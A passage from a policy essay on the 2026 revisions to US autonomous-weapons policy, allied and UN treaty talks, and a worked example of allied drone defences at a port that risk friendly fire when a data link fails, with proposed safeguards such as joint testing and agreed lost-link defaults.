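Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants a treaty on such weapons, wrote that the revision did not radically change the 2012 policy. Later that year, DefenseScoop (2023) reported that officials had repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the reviewers actually ask about interactions.

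### Faster approvals in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to complete it and required annual reviews after that. There was no public sign of the new text by early December.

In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose that the revised directive count any software that can select and engage targets as an autonomous weapon, including software that directs a whole force. They argue that software can now combine sensor data, assign targets and decide when to strike, yet people still read the directive as if it covered only the drone or missile that hits the target.

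This would close part of the gap, because conflicts between drones often begin in the software that assigns their tasks. It could also bring so many planning tools under review that three senior officials would have little time for each. It would not help when two allied systems use separate software in the same airspace.

Other changes have aimed at speed. On 28 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on counter-drone systems. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and that legal reviews should take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the information they need. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Reusing good test results makes sense, but an official could easily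 overlook a new risk when the system and its purpose stay the same, as when an ally stations interceptor drones beside an American jammer.

Under the memorandum, the Pentagon will also adapt software that assigns radio frequencies so that it covers counter-drone equipment, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. This could prevent some friendly jamming.

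Monitoring after fielding may be weak. GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems once in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage. The office that teaches the Pentagon's responsible AI guidelines had filled only three of its 10 posts.

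A new command could take charge of testing systems together. On 30 September Hegseth started Project Agincourt, an effort to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the project's leaders want this command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a rival proposal from the Senate Armed Services Committee that would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests. That authority would matter a great deal, because each service now has little reason to pay for a test meant mainly to protect another service's equipment.

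### Allied policy and the UN talks

NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021. One calls for testing each system within its stated uses, through NATO or national procedures, and another calls for the ability to switch off a system that does not behave as intended. Because national procedures are enough, two allies can each properly certify a system without running the two together. Britain's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like NATO's principles, it does not specify how a weapon should behave alongside an ally's.

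Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that limits particular kinds of arms. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. In 2021 most members wanted to start negotiating binding rules, but others, mainly Russia, the United States, India and Israel, stopped them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021).

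A group of government experts then drafted possible elements of an agreement. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), its draft of 18 December, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". A radar, a computer and a launcher on one network could therefore count as a single weapon, which is broader than the usual reading of the American directive. Two allied systems that only avoid interfering with each other would probably still count as two weapons.

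The group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Türkiye stated for the record that the report's references to control and human judgment created no new legal standards, according to another United Nations transcript. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. Proposals like this follow from the law of war, which mainly protects civilians and people who are no longer fighting. That law contains very little about accidentally firing on allies, so even a strong treaty might leave that problem to armed forces.

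Support for a treaty was broad before the review conference in November. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that on 23 October the Peruvian diplomat who was to chair the relevant committee proposed talks leading to a "draft protocol" by 2028, and that six days later 163 countries backed a resolution on the subject at the UN.

The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker agreement. Governments agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over two years but did not commit to binding rules. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The experts may still recommend a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Until at least 2028, therefore, no international rule will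 settle how allied systems should work together, and coalitions will have to make their own arrangements.

### Two drone defences at one port

Suppose an American unit and an allied unit are defending the same port. The Americans have automatic guns that can hit drones up to 2 kilometres away. The allies have 30 interceptor drones, which patrol 5 kilometres out and ram attackers. The interceptors are too small to carry IFF, so a data link sends their positions to the guns' computer, which uses them to block fire at the interceptors. Forty enemy drones are approaching when the link drops.

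The allies programmed their interceptors to return to a landing pad inside the port if they lose contact. The Americans programmed their guns to treat any unidentified small drone flying towards the port as hostile. Each choice is sensible on its own, but together they send the interceptors into the guns' fire. At 50 metres per second, the interceptors cover the 3 kilometres to the edge of the guns' range in 60 seconds. Up to 70 drones are then approaching the guns, 30 of them friendly.

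The 2023 directive does not require senior review of the American guns if an operator supervises them, and it does not apply to the allied interceptors.

**Testing the systems together.** The two units could have found this conflict in an afternoon by flying the interceptors near the guns, with the guns unloaded, and switching off the link. The test needs both countries' crews, a safe range and permission to use the frequencies. Its results go out of date when either ally updates its software. If each does so four times a year, there are eight new combinations to check. The allies could simulate minor updates and save live tests for changes to identification, navigation or lost-link behaviour.

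**Agreeing what happens when the link fails.** Suppose the interceptors stop 60 per cent of the 40 drones and the guns stop 75 per cent of those that get past. With both working, 16 drones get past the interceptors and 4 of those get past the guns. The table shows three possible defaults if the link stays down for the whole raid.

| Default after losing the link | Enemy drones that get through | Main danger |
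|---|---|---|
| Interceptors land outside the guns' range, guns keep firing | 10 | The guns run out of ammunition |
| Guns stop, interceptors keep hunting | 16 | Nothing protects the port at close range |
| Both keep fighting in separate areas | 4 | An interceptor strays into the guns' area |

Stopping everything would be safest for the interceptors but worst for the port. The third default is better, provided the interceptors stay at least 3 kilometres out, which leaves a 1-kilometre gap. If the enemy also jams satellite navigation and an interceptor's position error grows by 5 metres per second, the gap protects it for about 200 seconds. After that, it should land at an agreed place outside the guns' range.

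When the link drops, the gun crew needs to know at once that the interceptors' positions are out of date. After ten seconds, an interceptor could be 500 metres from its last reported position, but its old symbol on the screen can look just like a new one. The display could show the age of each report and mark the whole link as down. The 2023 directive requires clear feedback on a weapon's own status, but the guns could meet that requirement without showing whether an ally's data is current.

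Too many alarms also cause trouble. If the link drops out briefly dozens of times a day, crews will learn to ignore the warning, just as the Gettysburg's crew had grown used to repeated IFF faults. Waiting five seconds before sounding the alarm would prevent many false ones, but an interceptor can fly 250 metres in that time.

**Naming one person in charge.** When the link drops, somebody has to decide whether to change the boundary between the two units or tell one of them to stop. If each crew calls its own national headquarters, the 60 seconds will probably run out before either gets an answer. The allies could put one officer in charge of the port's airspace, with power to stop both systems, and name a deputy from the other country to take over if the officer stops responding. Each government would give up some control, and may insist on keeping the right to withdraw its unit. It could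 do so before or after a raid without leaving the crews unsure whom to obey during one.

**Making sure a stop order arrives.** A stop order sent only over the failed link will not reach anyone. The guns stay in one place, so the port can connect them by telephone cable, which an enemy cannot jam by radio. The interceptors need a second radio channel. Every system should acknowledge the order so that the officer can see which ones have not stopped. The signals also need protection, or an enemy could disarm the port by forging a stop order.

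The officer can also give each weapon permission that expires unless renewed. If the guns engage a new target every five seconds, a 30-second permission allows up to six more engagements after the officer decides to stop. A 10-second permission allows only two, but an enemy who blocks the signal for 10 seconds can stop the guns from firing. A short permission is probably reasonable for fixed guns connected by cable, but the interceptors would need a longer one.

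**Using different models and sensors.** Suppose a camera and a radar each recognise 95 per cent of enemy drones and each mistake 5 per cent of friendly drones for enemies. If their errors are independent and the guns fire only when both identify a drone as an enemy, the share of friendly drones mistaken for enemies falls from one in 20 to one in 400. But the share of enemy drones recognised also falls, to about 90 per cent, so the system would fail to recognise about four of 40 enemy drones instead of two.

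For this to work, the two sensors have to make different errors. Buying from two companies costs more and does not ensure that they will. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June memorandum calls for AI models from multiple vendors, but if those vendors trained their models on the same pictures, the models may well make the same mistakes. Testers should compare which objects each model gets wrong, as well as how often it gets them wrong.

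**Practising with the network down and enough people.** Voice radio cannot fully replace the link. Controllers in the F-15 exercises typically read out three tracks every ten seconds. At that rate, reading out the positions of 30 interceptors would take 100 seconds, and by then each could have flown 5 kilometres. But an allied liaison officer sitting with the gun crew could pass on one useful sentence, such as "all interceptors are beyond three kilometres". Crews will do this reliably only if they have rehearsed it under pressure, ideally in drills where the link fails without warning.

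Filling the liaison officer's post day and night takes 168 hours a week, or more than four people working 40 hours each. On most days they will have little to do, so a budget office will be tempted to cut the post, as it would be to cut a spare gun crew. Rochlin and Demchak described that temptation in 1991.

### Objections to the safeguards

Safeguards that add a human decision are hardest to apply during a mass attack. An enemy drone flying at 50 metres per second crosses the guns' 2 kilometres of range in 40 seconds. An operator who needs five seconds to check each drone can check only eight in that time, half of the 16 that get past the interceptors. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 and wrote that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".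 A Pentagon official told NDTV that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

Scharre's preferred safeguard, a person who approves each shot, would therefore fail at this port. Other safeguards take almost no time during the raid because the allies prepare them beforehand. If the interceptors and all other friendly aircraft are already more than 2 kilometres away, one decision can release the guns against everything inside that range. The crew can then supervise the zone instead of each target. A commander may still have to accept some risk to a friendly aircraft that cannot leave in time, and automating the guns does not make that choice easier.

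CSIS raises a second objection, that caution is a disadvantage when an opponent accepts more risk. Bondar and Mande write that Russia is using fully autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from every engagement, so "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". They also write that nobody has yet fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish, although Russia has come closest, so the size of its lead is unclear. They propose experimenting now in American exercises and studying how each system behaves and where it fails. This proposal is compatible with the safeguards, and the exercises would be a good place to test allied systems together.

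Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, replied more cautiously, writing to Hegseth a week after the June memorandum. He warned that an enemy might deliberately trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting friendly forces or civilians so that the host country would restrict American bases or flights. He gave no example of anyone planning this, and asked whether the Pentagon had studied it. But enemies do have an incentive to try it, and at the port, one who knew about the conflict between the guns and the interceptors would only need to jam the link.

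Allies may also refuse to reveal enough for joint safeguards to work. The Americans might not want to disclose how their guns recognise a drone, and the allies might hide the weaknesses of their interceptors. However, each can bring sealed equipment to a test range and let the other watch what it does, without exchanging designs. For daily operations they need to share only a few facts, mainly the frequencies they use, where each weapon may fire and what it does when its link fails.

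Even those facts are sensitive. An enemy who learned that the interceptors land after 200 seconds without navigation could jam them for 200 seconds and then attack. The allies can vary the landing time and place, but must then tell each other about every change. If a government will not share even this much, it is safer to give its unit a separate area, even though some weapons will go unused. Gallego also asked whether allies were being told about autonomous weapons in their territory, a much lower standard than testing the weapons with those allies.

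The last objection is that nobody can test every combination, since even ten systems with four settings each have more than a million. But if engineers mainly want to catch conflicts between two systems, they only need to cover 720 pairs of settings, and one test with all ten systems running covers 45 of them. They therefore need at least 16 tests, and in practice a few dozen well-chosen ones are enough.

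Some evidence suggests that testing small combinations of conditions catches most faults. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported in 2004 that most failures in the software they studied depended on only one or two conditions, and none on more than six. But their examples included medical devices and a web browser, which did not face an enemy searching for a combination the testers had missed.

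GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) recommends that the Pentagon test repeatedly and use digital tools, as leading companies do. This would make it cheaper to rerun such tests after each update. Digital tests still depend on a good simulation, which the Army has struggled to provide for IBCS.

Some dangerous combinations will get through any test programme, so the port's commanders also need to limit what an untested combination can do. For example, they could load the guns for ten engagements at a time and have the crew release the next ten. In a raid that brought 16 drones within range, the crew would have to do this once, in the middle of the fight.
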